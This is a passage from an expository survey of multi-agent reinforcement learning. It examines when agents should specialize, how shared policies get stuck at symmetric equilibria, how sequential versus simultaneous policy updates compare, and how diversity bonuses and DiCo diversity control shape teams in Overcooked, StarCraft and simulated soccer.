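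Amir and colleagues also searched for rewards that favor specialists without using the theorems. Their algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), runs a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same simulated environment and calculates the difference in their returns. Because the simulator is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the environment's settings would affect this difference. It adjusts the settings to increase the difference, lets both teams continue training, and repeats. Reversing the adjustment finds environments where a shared network is enough.

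The settings in the reported runs were two numbers that control the curvature of the inner and outer aggregators. In one version, each aggregator is a weighted average in which an entry x has weight proportional to eᵗˣ. This is the mean at t = 0, and it approaches the maximum as t grows and the minimum as t becomes more negative. With two agents and two tasks, an inner setting of 2 and an outer setting of 0 guarantee a gain of at least 0.38.

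In Multi-goal-capture, HetGPS started with the inner and outer settings at 0, then raised the inner one and lowered the outer one. It changed them in the same directions when the aggregators were sums of powers. This agrees with the theory, but the search could vary only the reward's curvature in a single environment, so it could not have found that walls or distances matter more.

### Work that agents can do side by side

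Mieczkowski and colleagues treat walls and distances as central to whether agents should specialize. They start with the time a job takes and estimate how much faster the work would go if every agent did the whole job independently. Two such generalists have little reason to specialize if they work nearly twice as fast as one, but dividing the job may be better if they keep waiting for each other.

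The theory adapts Amdahl's law, a formula from the 1960s for how much extra processors speed up a computation. Suppose step i takes a share fᵢ of a lone agent's time and has room for Cᵢ agents at once. The speed-up from N agents is then at most

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / min(N, Cᵢ)), summed over the steps.

Suppose making a soup takes 20 seconds, 10 of them at a pot that only one agent can use. Two agents halve the time for the other steps but not for the pot, so the formula gives a speed-up of 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. With a second pot, the speed-up is 2. Mieczkowski and colleagues call this potential for simultaneous work "task parallelizability", and their version of the formula also accounts for narrow passages where agents get in each other's way.

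The number 1.33 rests on the strong assumption that generalists queue for the pot instead of overlapping their steps. If one agent uses the pot while the other does everything else, the pot is never idle and the team finishes a soup every 10 seconds, twice as fast as a lone agent. Two generalists can do this too if they take turns, with one always at the pot while the other is elsewhere. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model leaves out agents who switch roles.

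### Specialists in the kitchen

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the theory in the cooking game Overcooked, where agents carry ingredients to a pot, fetch a bowl and serve the soup. They generated 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans, varying the recipe and the number and position of the workstations. For each kitchen, they ran training five times, with a separate network for each of the two agents, and kept the run with the highest reward. They measured specialization by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two agents' actions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

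Most teams were at one extreme or the other, with a JSD above 0.9 in 49% of cases and below 0.1 in 22%. The average was 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in those with two, and it rose from 0.61 in the least congested floor plans to 0.86 in the most congested. Adding other workstations, such as bowls, made no clear difference. This makes sense if cooking is the slow step, since a second bowl does little for a team waiting for the pot.

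The correlation between predicted parallelizability and JSD was −0.486. The sign is as predicted, but parallelizability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. A classifier that used it to sort teams into specialists and generalists, with the cutoff at a JSD of 0.5, was right 74.2% of the time. Calling every team specialized would have done about as well, since 74.9% were. Parallelizability was still somewhat informative, because 46% of the teams the classifier labeled generalists were generalists, compared with 25% of all teams.

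Kitchen size partly explains the weak fit. Teams in larger kitchens specialized more, even after the analysis controlled for bottlenecks. The second experiment held size constant by using a five-by-five grid for every kitchen. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 90.9%. Average JSD was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test set may have been very small. Averaging the results over workstation positions leaves 36 cases (six floor plans × two pot counts × three recipes), and the reported scores are exactly what one mistake in a test set of 11 would produce. The correlation is better evidence, but it is only moderate.

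A later version of the paper adds two standard benchmarks at opposite extremes: the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where any number of units can attack at once, and the Multi-Particle Environment, where each target has room for one agent. Measured specialization was close to the theory's prediction in both. The StarCraft result is surprising because Hu and colleagues found that agents divided up roles in StarCraft battles even when all units were of one type. The two papers measure specialization differently, so their results need not contradict each other.

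### Larger kitchens and the wrong specialists

The third Overcooked experiment tested whether kitchen size alone can make agents specialize. It used kitchens of seven sizes, which differed only in the number of empty cells and all had the same best strategy. In one condition the agents could explore the added cells, while in the other they could observe them but not reach them. For soups with three onions, the best strategy was for both agents to work as generalists, with a JSD of 0.

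On the three-onion soup, the agents' average JSD rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The theory predicted that generalists would do better, but the agents became specialists. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specializing makes learning easier, since each agent has to master only a few paths and workstations. A specialist pair can then be a local optimum, because if one agent only fetches onions and the other only serves, neither gains much from learning a little of the other's job.

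The evidence is weaker that this happens even when the agents can't explore the added space. In that condition, JSD had almost no correlation with kitchen size (−0.04). Yet the six larger kitchens all had a higher average JSD than the smallest, from 0.48 to 0.99, and a lower reward. These numbers fit a jump after the first enlargement better than a steady rise.

For the simpler one-onion soup, a larger area to explore raised JSD but had no clear effect on reward. The cause of the poor results on the three-onion soup is uncertain. The agents may have earned less because they specialized, or the larger kitchens may have made all learning harder and left the agents with whatever partial routines they found first.

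### Where the two accounts differ

The two theories can make conflicting predictions about the same kitchen. In the earlier example, only one agent can use the pot at a time. If the score is how much of the day the pot is in use, two agents that each use it half the day score the same as one agent that uses it all day. The score depends only on the agents' total effort, so Theorem 3.2 applies and the curvature theory predicts no gain from specializing. Parallelizability instead predicts that generalists will lose time waiting and that specialists will emerge.

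These predictions differ because of the time and effort needed to take turns. If agents can swap places instantly and always know whose turn it is, a bottleneck gives them no reason to specialize. If they have to walk across the kitchen between steps, or can't coordinate their timing, staying at one station saves them time. The curvature theory doesn't account for walking or waiting. Amir and colleagues list the effect of transition dynamics, the rules by which actions change the environment, as the main open question. Parallelizability accounts for distances and bottlenecks but not for the effort of coordinating, which Mieczkowski and colleagues note may grow with the size of the team.

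Parallelizability, in turn, does not account for the shape of the reward. In Overcooked, each soup adds to the team's reward, and a kitchen with two pots lets generalists make two soups at once. If the team were rewarded only for serving an onion soup and a tomato soup together, each agent might do better by specializing in one kind, regardless of the number of pots. The curvature theory can represent that change directly, with an outer minimum over the two kinds of soup. Neither theory covers agents with different equipment, which may benefit from specializing even when the reward is a plain sum and no agent has to wait.

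The two theories also differ on which quantities matter at scale. Under an inner maximum and an outer minimum, adding agents does not raise the gain once there are as many agents as tasks, but adding tasks does. Given enough agents, the gain is 0.5 for two tasks and 0.9 for ten. Under parallelizability, adding agents matters if the number of workstations stays the same. When half the work needs a single pot, ten generalists are only 1.82 times as fast as one, and no number of them can be more than twice as fast. Adding pots removes this limit. Neither theory includes model size, although the third Overcooked experiment suggests that whether a team finds the strategy that suits it can depend on how well a network can learn a large kitchen.

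## Local optima in teams with a common reward

Agents with a common reward have the same goal but may not reach it. The specialist cooks in the large kitchens shared the reward for every soup, yet they may have settled at a local optimum. Small games that can be solved exactly show how this can happen, and how agents with the same goal can undo each other's progress.

### Two taxis that toss coins

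*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis that serve two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The taxis receive a reward of 2 if they take one group each. If both drive to the same place, they receive 1, because the other group gets no ride.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second taxi drive to work. The expected reward is

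U = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

If both taxis must follow the same policy, then p = q, and U is highest when both equal ½. Each taxi then chooses its destination at random, so they go to different places half the time. The expected reward is 1.5, compared with 2 under a fixed division of labor.

Two coin-tossing taxis are at a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Wherever the first taxi goes, the second goes to the other place half the time. The slope of U with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which is 0 when q is ½.

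The taxis can improve if both change their policies. If one taxi raises its probability of driving to work to 0.6 and the other lowers its own to 0.4, the expected reward rises to 1.52. If both raise it to 0.6, the reward falls to 1.48. If training keeps the two policies identical, both probabilities can only change together, which lowers the reward, so the reward stays at 1.5.

### Why these optima are equilibria

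The taxis illustrate a general theorem. Agents are interchangeable if swapping their policies never changes the team's reward, and a set of policies is symmetric if interchangeable agents all use the same one. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-reward game, a symmetric set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no small change that preserves the symmetry improves the reward. This means that no agent can improve the reward by changing only its own policy, however large the change.

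The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the expected reward by switching to some action, and that it and all the agents interchangeable with it each shift a tiny probability to that action. Usually no agent's action changes. When a change does occur, it nearly always involves just one agent, and by assumption such a change raises the expected reward. With ten agents that each change their action with probability 0.001, exactly one changes in 0.99% of cases and two or more change in 0.0045%. A smaller shift makes changes by two or more agents as rare as necessary relative to changes by one. A small enough symmetric shift would therefore raise the expected reward, so the team could not have been at a symmetric local optimum.

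A symmetric equilibrium need not be a local optimum. In another version of the game, each group is large enough to need both taxis, so the reward is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but its expected reward of 0.5 is the lowest of any symmetric policy. The taxis do better if both favor the same destination, even slightly.

Emmons and colleagues conclude that once a team that trains one policy for all agents has reached a symmetric local optimum, letting a single agent continue to learn on its own cannot improve the team's reward. Any improvement requires at least two agents to change their policies.

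The theorem applies even to taxis with different starting points or abilities, which still count as interchangeable if the designer has to write their policies before knowing which taxi will get which policy. It also holds approximately when the agents' rewards differ slightly or training stops near an optimum. But it covers only optima among all possible probabilities of choosing each action, and a neural network may get stuck at a point that isn't one of these. The proof also fails for policies that can't move a little probability onto a single action, such as bell curves over a robot's velocity.

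### When small joint changes help

A second theorem in the same paper shows that a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum under small joint changes that may differ between agents only if it is deterministic, meaning that no agent randomizes. The coin-tossing taxis randomize, so they can improve by shifting their probabilities slightly in opposite directions.

This theorem excludes "degenerate" games, which have an equilibrium where ties between actions make the agents' choices irrelevant in a certain sense. In one such game, two agents earn a shared reward of 1 if at least one chooses action a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. Always choosing a is deterministic, but either agent can switch to another action without lowering the reward if the other keeps choosing a. If one shifts a little probability to b and the other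 shifts a little to c, the expected reward rises.

Agents with the same policy sometimes do better without specializing. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. With separate policies, the designer can assign one robot to b and the rest to c to earn the extra ε. Robots that share a policy and can't tell themselves apart have to divide the roles by chance. The best way to do this is for each to choose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, which produces exactly one b in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of attempts. They should all choose a unless ε is greater than about 1.58. If ε is 0.01, all choosing a earns 99% of the best possible reward, whereas dividing the roles by chance earns 39% on average.

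Separate policies don't guarantee the extra ε either. The better arrangement requires all ten robots to stop choosing a at the same time, and if only some of them do, the team earns 0. A team that starts by always choosing a will therefore keep choosing it if it learns in small steps.

To estimate how often symmetric optima involve randomizing, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions each. They searched for the best symmetric policies with 20 attempts per game. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best policies randomized in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. When the highest rewards always went to players who chose the same action, the best policies never randomized. Emmons and colleagues treat the first result as a warning, because an accidental change by one agent can give another a reason to change too. But this instability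 can also help a team that is still learning to leave a mediocre optimum, if its agents can adopt different policies.

### The cost of one policy for all

The taxis lose a quarter of the best reward by following the same policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) construct a game in which the loss from sharing a policy grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each of n agents, where n is even, chooses 0 or 1. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half chooses 0 and the second half chooses 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

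Agents with separate policies can always earn a reward of 1. If all n agents instead choose 0 with the same probability θ, the expected reward is 2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ², which peaks at 2/2ⁿ when θ = ½. This maximum is half of the best reward for two agents, an eighth for four, and 1/512, or about 0.2%, for ten.

This steep decline depends on the reward rule. The game rewards only two of the 252 ways to split ten agents into five that choose 0 and five that choose 1. If every even split earned 1, ten coin-tossing agents would earn 252/1,024, or about 25%, of the best reward on average. A less strict rule could give full reward for an even split and partial reward in proportion to the size of the smaller group. The table shows the share of the best reward that agents sharing one policy would earn under each rule.

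| Agents | Two particular splits earn 1 | Any even split earns 1 | Partial marks for uneven splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 8% | 92% |

In the last column, larger teams lose less because the share of coins that land heads gets closer to one half with more coins. The proposition therefore shows that one policy can be exponentially worse than several, but not that it usually gets worse as teams grow.

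The result also requires that the agents observe nothing that distinguishes them. If each agent observes its own number, a single network can represent the rule "choose 0 if your number is in the first half", which earns the full reward, although training may not find that rule. Kuba and colleagues also report that methods with shared networks win every game on most StarCraft maps, even with several types of unit.

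### Progress that cancels out

Unlike the taxis, agents in some games can each improve by acting alone, but their improvements don't combine. In a second game from Kuba and colleagues, two agents choose numbers a₁ and a₂ and both receive the product a₁a₂. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and adjusts only the mean as it learns. Since the draws are independent, the expected reward is the product of the means, μ₁μ₂.

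The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The first agent does better by raising its mean, because its partner's is positive, and the second does better by lowering its mean, because its partner's is negative. Kuba and colleagues let each agent move by up to 1.

If both agents move by 1 at the same time, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. Each agent made a change that would have helped if the other had stayed still. Another joint step of the same size returns the means to −0.25 and 0.25, so the agents can alternate between these two positions forever without the reward becoming positive.

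Updating the agents one at a time solves the problem. The first agent moves its mean to 0.75, which raises the expected reward to 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Because that mean is now positive, the second agent moves its own mean up instead of down. It reaches 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.9375.

Smaller steps are another remedy. If both agents move by s at the same time, the expected reward becomes −(0.25 − s)², which is better than −0.0625 for any s between 0 and 0.5. The conflict therefore comes from the size and timing of the steps, not from the goal. When two agents have separate parameters and one reward, their individual gradients are two parts of the gradient of that reward. If that gradient isn't zero, a small enough simultaneous step along it improves the reward.

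Agents can still get stuck when they take small steps. If both agents move by exactly 0.25, both means become 0 and neither agent has a reason to move, although the reward could be much higher. In this game, a slight imbalance is enough to escape, because a positive mean for one agent gives the other a reason to raise its own.

The largest safe step for each agent can shrink as a team grows. Suppose a packing station needs 100 items an hour, ten robots together bring 90, and the team loses more reward the further the total is from 100. If every robot brings ten more, the station receives 190. The total gets closer to 100 only if each robot adds fewer than two items. If a hundred robots together brought 90, each would have to add fewer than 0.2. A designer can avoid overshooting by reducing the step size as the team grows, or by letting the robots adjust one at a time, so that the first adds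 the missing ten items and the others add nothing.

### How agents can take turns

Kuba and colleagues turn this idea into a training method with a guarantee that the team's return never falls. It uses the advantage, which is how much more return the team can expect from a particular choice of actions than from its current policies. The advantage of a joint action is the sum of one term per agent:

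A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each term is the change in expected return from fixing one more agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. The terms sum to the total change because each one starts from the expected return where the previous one ended.

With the coin-tossing taxis, sending the first taxi to work has an advantage of 0, because the expected reward stays at 1.5. Once that choice is fixed, sending the second taxi home raises the reward from 1.5 to 2, an advantage of 0.5. The two advantages add up to the joint advantage of 0.5. The order matters because sending the second taxi home would also have an advantage of 0 if the first taxi's choice were unknown.

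In each round, the method updates the agents one by one in random order. Each agent maximizes a score, which is its own term minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. The term assumes that the agents updated earlier in the round already follow their new policies. The penalty is a constant C times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's old and new policies, in the state where they differ most. Any agent can score 0 by keeping its old policy, so the sum of the scores is never negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's expected return rises by at least that sum.

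They also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria if every order in which the agents can update has a fixed chance of occurring. This does not help the coin-tossing taxis, which are already at an equilibrium. The first taxi to update gains nothing by changing its policy, so it doesn't change, and neither does the second. In practice, errors in estimating the advantage might move one taxi away from its equilibrium policy and give the other a reason to respond.

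The guarantee covers only very small policy updates. The constant C is the largest possible advantage multiplied by 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Kuba and colleagues therefore replace the penalty in their two practical algorithms. Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) caps the average divergence between an agent's old and new policies. Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Both algorithms still update the agents in sequence but lose the strict guarantee.

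### Does taking turns work better?

In their main experiments, Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO and HAPPO, which update agents one at a time, with MAPPO, a widely used method that updates all agents at once. On three StarCraft maps, every method won all its games. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body, HATRPO and HAPPO earned more reward than MAPPO, and their lead grew with the number of agents. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the update order, because the agents shared a network under MAPPO but had separate networks under the other two methods. Some of the lead may come from the separate networks, which let a leg and an arm learn different movements.

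Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, give every agent its own network under every method. They find that updating agents one at a time causes a problem that grows with the size of the team. When an agent is updated, the data still come from the earlier agents' old policies. HAPPO corrects for this by weighting each recorded event by how much more or less likely it is under the earlier agents' new policies. The weight is a product with one factor per earlier agent. If 16 earlier agents have each become 1.5 times as likely to take the recorded action, the weight is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657.

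A few events with very large weights can dominate what the later agents learn. Le and Ta constructed a game in which the expected weight grows exponentially with an agent's place in the order. They also measured the effect in a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, where the variance of the advantage estimate reached about a million during training. Randomizing the order spreads the problem among the agents but does not remove it.

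They cap the weight at 1 to keep the variance bounded, which slightly biases the estimate. They prove that the method still approaches a Nash equilibrium. In tests, the capped version of HAPPO outperformed the original in most environments, and the capped version of HATRPO outperformed the original on every robot and StarCraft task. With three or fewer agents, the capped and original versions performed almost the same.

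The comparison with simultaneous updates is mixed. In a StarCraft battle of 27 identical units against 30, HAPPO was unstable and MAPPO did slightly better than the limited version, but MAPPO did worse in a battle with two types of unit. Le and Ta also found little difference between fixed and random update orders, contrary to what Kuba and colleagues had reported. These results do not support a general preference for taking turns in large teams.

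*COSAC* (2026) handles outdated data without the weights. It considers agents that act one after another, keeps the earlier agents' recorded actions, and evaluates the current agent's choice given those actions. This makes each comparison exact, but the comparisons are averaged over situations that arose under the earlier agents' old policies and may be rare under their new ones.

Updating agents in turn also works poorly when they partly share parameters. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that updating one agent then changes the others in its group before their turns. These early changes corrupt the comparison between old and new policies that the method uses to calculate its weights.

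Sequential training also takes longer with every added agent, whereas agents under MAPPO can train in parallel, as Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026) note in *ACPO*. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses simultaneous updates and relies on clipping, the same limit on changes in probability that HAPPO uses, to keep them small. Its method compares all agents with one shared reference policy, which would keep shifting if they updated in turn. Clipping works like the step limit in the product game, but the packing station would need a limit that becomes stricter as the team grows, and a limit for each agent doesn't do this automatically.

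Sequential updates have a similar requirement. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to teams of language models and derives a lower bound on the improvement in each round. If each of n agents may change its policy by a divergence of at most δ, the bound includes a penalty proportional to n√δ. With ten times as many agents, the limit δ must be a hundredth as large to keep the penalty constant.

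The experiments by Xie and colleagues provide less evidence about timing. They compare a team of three 4-billion-parameter models with larger single models and with teams that debate or play assigned roles, so the order of updates is only one of several differences. The paper reports the team's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, as 86.3% in the results table but 70.3% in the text. A single model with 32 billion parameters scored 81.4%, so the team outperformed it only if the table is correct.

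### Equilibria that taking turns cannot leave

Even perfect sequential updates can end at an equilibrium far from the best outcome. In a game that Matsunaga and colleagues take from earlier work, two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C, but −20 if they choose differently. If both start by choosing A with probability 0.6, they end up choosing A whether they update together or in turn, and earn 5 instead of 20.

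This happens because each agent treats its partner's current policy as fixed. If the partner chooses A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each, then the average reward is −5 for choosing A, −14 for B and −12 for C. So both agents move toward A, which makes A even more attractive. Against a partner that chooses only between A and C, switching to C gives a higher average reward only if the partner chooses C at least 38% of the time.

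The method in *ACPO* lets agents anticipate how others will respond. It treats a simultaneous decision as a sequence in which each agent knows the action probabilities of the agents before it, but not their actual actions. The first agent's estimate of a policy's value includes the later agents' responses to it. If the first agent commits to C, the second does best by choosing C too, so the first agent values C at 20 and A at 5. The same reasoning leads the taxis to stop tossing coins, because a taxi that commits to driving to work can count on the other to drive home.

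*SeeUPO* (2026) proves that updating agents in reverse order is enough to reach the global optimum when they act in a fixed order and the environment's state does not change between turns. The last agent first learns the best response to whatever came before, and the earlier agents then learn with that response in place. The paper notes that in cooperative games without this structure, learning is guaranteed to reach only a Nash equilibrium, and only if the update order is random.

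Matsunaga and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best joint policy when the agents can store a separate value for every situation. With neural networks they have only experimental evidence. Their method outperformed the alternatives in simulated warehouses, StarCraft battles and robot control, by a wider margin in larger teams. The method also requires each agent to calculate what the agents before it are likely to do. That is simple when all agents observe the same state and have copies of each other's policies, but when they observe different things, each can only estimate the probabilities of the others' actions.

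## Training methods that push agents to differ

Agents with a common reward can get stuck because they are too alike, as the coin-tossing taxis do. A designer can reward agents for differing, fix how much they differ, or make teammates compete, instead of waiting for useful differences to emerge.

### A bonus for being recognizable

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for behavior that reveals which of them produced it. Their bonus approximates the mutual information between an agent's identity, id, and its trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of its observations and actions:

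I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id) = E[log (p(τ | id) / p(τ))].

H(τ) is the entropy of the trajectories pooled across all agents, and H(τ | id) is the entropy that remains once the acting agent is known. Suppose four agents start at a crossing with four corridors. If each always takes a different corridor, H(τ) is 2 bits and H(τ | id) is 0, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If each picks a corridor at random, both entropies are 2 bits and the mutual information is 0, even though the team visits every corridor. The mutual information is also 0 if all four always take the same corridor.

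When every agent contributes equally, this quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents, calculated over whole trajectories. The bonus therefore trains agents directly to increase a measure of specialization.

Long trajectories are too varied for anyone to calculate p(τ) directly, so Li and colleagues break the logarithm into steps:

log (p(τ | id) / p(τ)) = log (p(o₀ | id) / p(o₀)) + Σ log (p(aₜ | τₜ, id) / p(aₜ | τₜ)) + Σ log (p(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ, id) / p(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ)).

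The first term depends only on where the environment places the agents, so the method ignores it. The second, the action term, is large when agents with the same history choose different actions. The third, the observation term, is large when knowing an agent's identity makes its next observation easier to predict. The method estimates the action term from the values that the agents' networks assign to each action, and the observation term with another network that learns to predict observations. It then trains the team on r + βb, where r is the task reward, b is the estimated bonus and β is its weight.

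Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, use a simpler bonus. They train a classifier to predict which agent made an observation, and reward each agent with the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct answer. This probability is 0.25 for four indistinguishable agents and approaches 1 as they become easier to tell apart. Jiang and Lu point out that the method may fail in two situations. If all agents observe the full state, their observations are identical, so the classifier can't tell the agents apart. If each observation includes the agent's number, the classifier can identify the agent from that number and ignore its behavior.

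Li and colleagues also limit how much their agents differ. Each agent adds a private estimate of an action's value to an estimate that all agents share, and a penalty keeps the private part small. They tested this in Pac-Men, a maze where four agents start in a central room and look for food in four outer rooms. The private estimates mattered most in the central room and the corridors, where the agents had to go separate ways, while the shared estimate dominated in the outer rooms, where they all searched the same way.

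In 2021 the full method had the best results on several football and StarCraft tests. Without the penalty, its performance in a StarCraft battle of six units against 24 fell to about the level of a method with no diversity bonus. Performance fell similarly when the bonus rewarded varied trajectories without linking them to agents' identities. Li and colleagues conclude that too much diversity harms cooperation. However, removing the penalty also reduces how much the agents learn from each other, which could explain part of the drop.

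### When the bonus outweighs the task

A bonus for differing can change which behavior is best. Suppose two robots can each unload at a near dock or a far dock, and each dock has room for both. A robot earns the team a reward of 1 at the near dock and 0.6 at the far dock. The designer adds a bonus of β for every bit of mutual information between the robots' identities and their choices.

| Choice | Task reward | Mutual information (bits) | Total if β = 0.2 | Total if β = 1 |
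|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One at each | 1.6 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Both far | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When β is 1, the robots do best by splitting up, although this lowers the task reward by a fifth. Splitting up becomes the best choice once β exceeds 0.4, the amount of task reward lost by doing so. A team that already uses the near dock may not switch right away. If one robot shifts a small probability x to the far dock, the team loses 0.4x in task reward and gains a bonus of only about βx/2. Staying together therefore remains a local optimum when β is between 0.4 and 0.8, even though splitting up would be better.

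The bonus can also reward differences that have no effect on the task. If two robots spin in opposite directions between orders, the spinning alone identifies them. Mutual information can't exceed 1 bit for two agents, so they would then get no further bonus for dividing up the racks.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to diversity bonuses because the bonuses change the objective, so the best policy for the new objective may not be the best for the task. They add that a designer may have to retune the bonus extensively for each new task.

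One remedy is annealing, which lowers β toward 0 during training so that only the task reward counts by the end. In the example, the robot at the far dock would then return to the near one, where it earns 0.4 more. Annealing can also preserve useful differences. If a bonus leads the two taxis to choose different destinations, neither has a reason to change after the bonus disappears. But agents also have no reason to leave a bad division of labor that is an equilibrium, so annealing does not guarantee that the team finds the task's best solution.

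### Fixing the amount of diversity

Bettini and colleagues leave the reward alone and constrain the policies instead. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), sets the team's System Neural Diversity (SND), the average distance between its agents' policies, to a level that the designer chooses. Each policy is the sum of a shared part, πₕ, and an agent's own deviation, δᵢ, which the method rescales:

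πᵢ(o) = πₕ(o) + (SND_target / SND_δ) · δᵢ(o).

SND_δ is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. Suppose that for some observation the shared part outputs a speed of 0.5, and two robots have deviations of 0.2 and −0.1, which are 0.3 apart. If the target is 0.6, the method doubles the deviations, and the robots drive at 0.9 and 0.3, which are 0.6 apart.

This works because the shared part cancels out of the difference between any two agents, and the scaling factor multiplies every difference by the same amount. Bettini and colleagues prove that the resulting SND equals the target for the policy forms they use. During training, they estimate SND_δ from recent observations and update the estimate gradually, so the measured diversity can overshoot or fluctuate before it settles.

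The target sets only how much the agents differ on average, and they learn where to differ. In one test, two robots had to reach different goals. They learned to act most differently when they were between the goals, where they needed to go in opposite directions, and alike where both goals lay in the same direction. Reward rose with the target up to a point. At a target of 1.5, training became unstable because the robots had to differ even where they should have acted alike.

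DiCo can also help a team find a better strategy. In a game of tag, two chasers with separate networks and no constraint both ran straight at the escapee, and their SND was 0.3. Chasers with a target SND of 0.3 did equally well, but those with a target of 0.6 earned almost double the reward. They learned to split up around obstacles, trap the escapee in a corner, or have one block its escape while the other tagged it.

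DiCo avoids changing the objective, but it can still exclude the best solution. When Bettini and colleagues gave two robots the same goal, the best policy had an SND of 0, and reward fell as the target SND rose. At a target of 1, only one robot reached the goal. In another test, four robots inside a box had to push it to a goal, and they learned faster with a target of 0 or 0.1 than with unconstrained diversity.

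Policies can also satisfy the constraint without making the robots move differently. If a policy outputs a speed above a robot's maximum, the simulator caps it, so two outputs may be far apart but produce the same movement. Bettini and colleagues discourage this by adding a training penalty for outputs outside the allowed range.

The designer therefore has to know how much diversity a task needs. One solution is to set a minimum or maximum and rescale the deviations only when diversity crosses that limit. Another is to train teams at several levels of diversity, including 0, and keep the one that performs best. This makes it unlikely that useless diversity is selected, but it multiplies the amount of training.

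Bettini and colleagues also outline an automatic version that trains teams at one level of diversity, compares a measure such as performance with a desired value, and adjusts the level before training again. With positive settings, it raises diversity whenever performance is too low. In the task with a single goal, this would lower performance further, so the designer still needs to know whether diversity helps.

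### Soccer, foraging and a narrowing gap

DiCo lets researchers compare teams trained at different levels of diversity. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) do this in simulated soccer. The players share a reward for goals and for moving the ball toward the opponents' goal. They first learn to score on an empty field, then face scripted opponents that gradually become faster and more accurate. A team is rated 1 if it scores in every match and −1 if its opponents do.

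In two-against-two games where players could only push the ball, teams with an SND of 0.2 did best, ahead of those with 0.1 or 0.5. When players could also kick, the best level was 0.75. Teams with an SND of 0 usually chased the ball together and had nobody to defend when they lost it.

In five-against-five games without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1, compared with 0.75 for homogeneous teams. One player in a diverse team became a goalkeeper, although all five had the same body and nothing in the reward was specific to that role. With kicking, teams with no limit on diversity became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. Each result comes from three training runs, and the researchers tried several levels of diversity, so the advantage of the best level may be partly luck.

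The researchers then played their best diverse team of five against their best homogeneous one. Both had scored almost every time against the scripted opponents. The diverse team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches and had the ball more often. Matches could end without a goal, so the size of its advantage depends on the number of draws. Only one team of each kind took part, so the result may not hold for other teams trained in the same way.

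Diversity had a clearer benefit when the players' bodies differed. Each team had a large, slow goalie, medium defenders, and small, fast attackers, and always started in the same formation during training. When the players were then lined up in random order, those in the diverse team kept their roles, but those in the homogeneous team all played alike because they had been using their starting positions to tell which role to play.

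To test exploration, Bettini and colleagues adapted the Pac-Men environment. Four agents start at a crossing of corridors with relative lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 2, and receive a reward only when one of them finds food at the end of a corridor. They set a minimum SND instead of an exact level. Only teams with a high minimum found the food in all four corridors, and those with a minimum of 2 or more learned fastest.

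The homogeneous team had little chance of doing well in this test. Its agents observed only the cells around them and all started in the same place, so a shared policy sent them the same way. A shared network that also receives each agent's number is a fairer comparison. Those agents could take different corridors, but they still learned more slowly and earned less reward than the teams with a high minimum.

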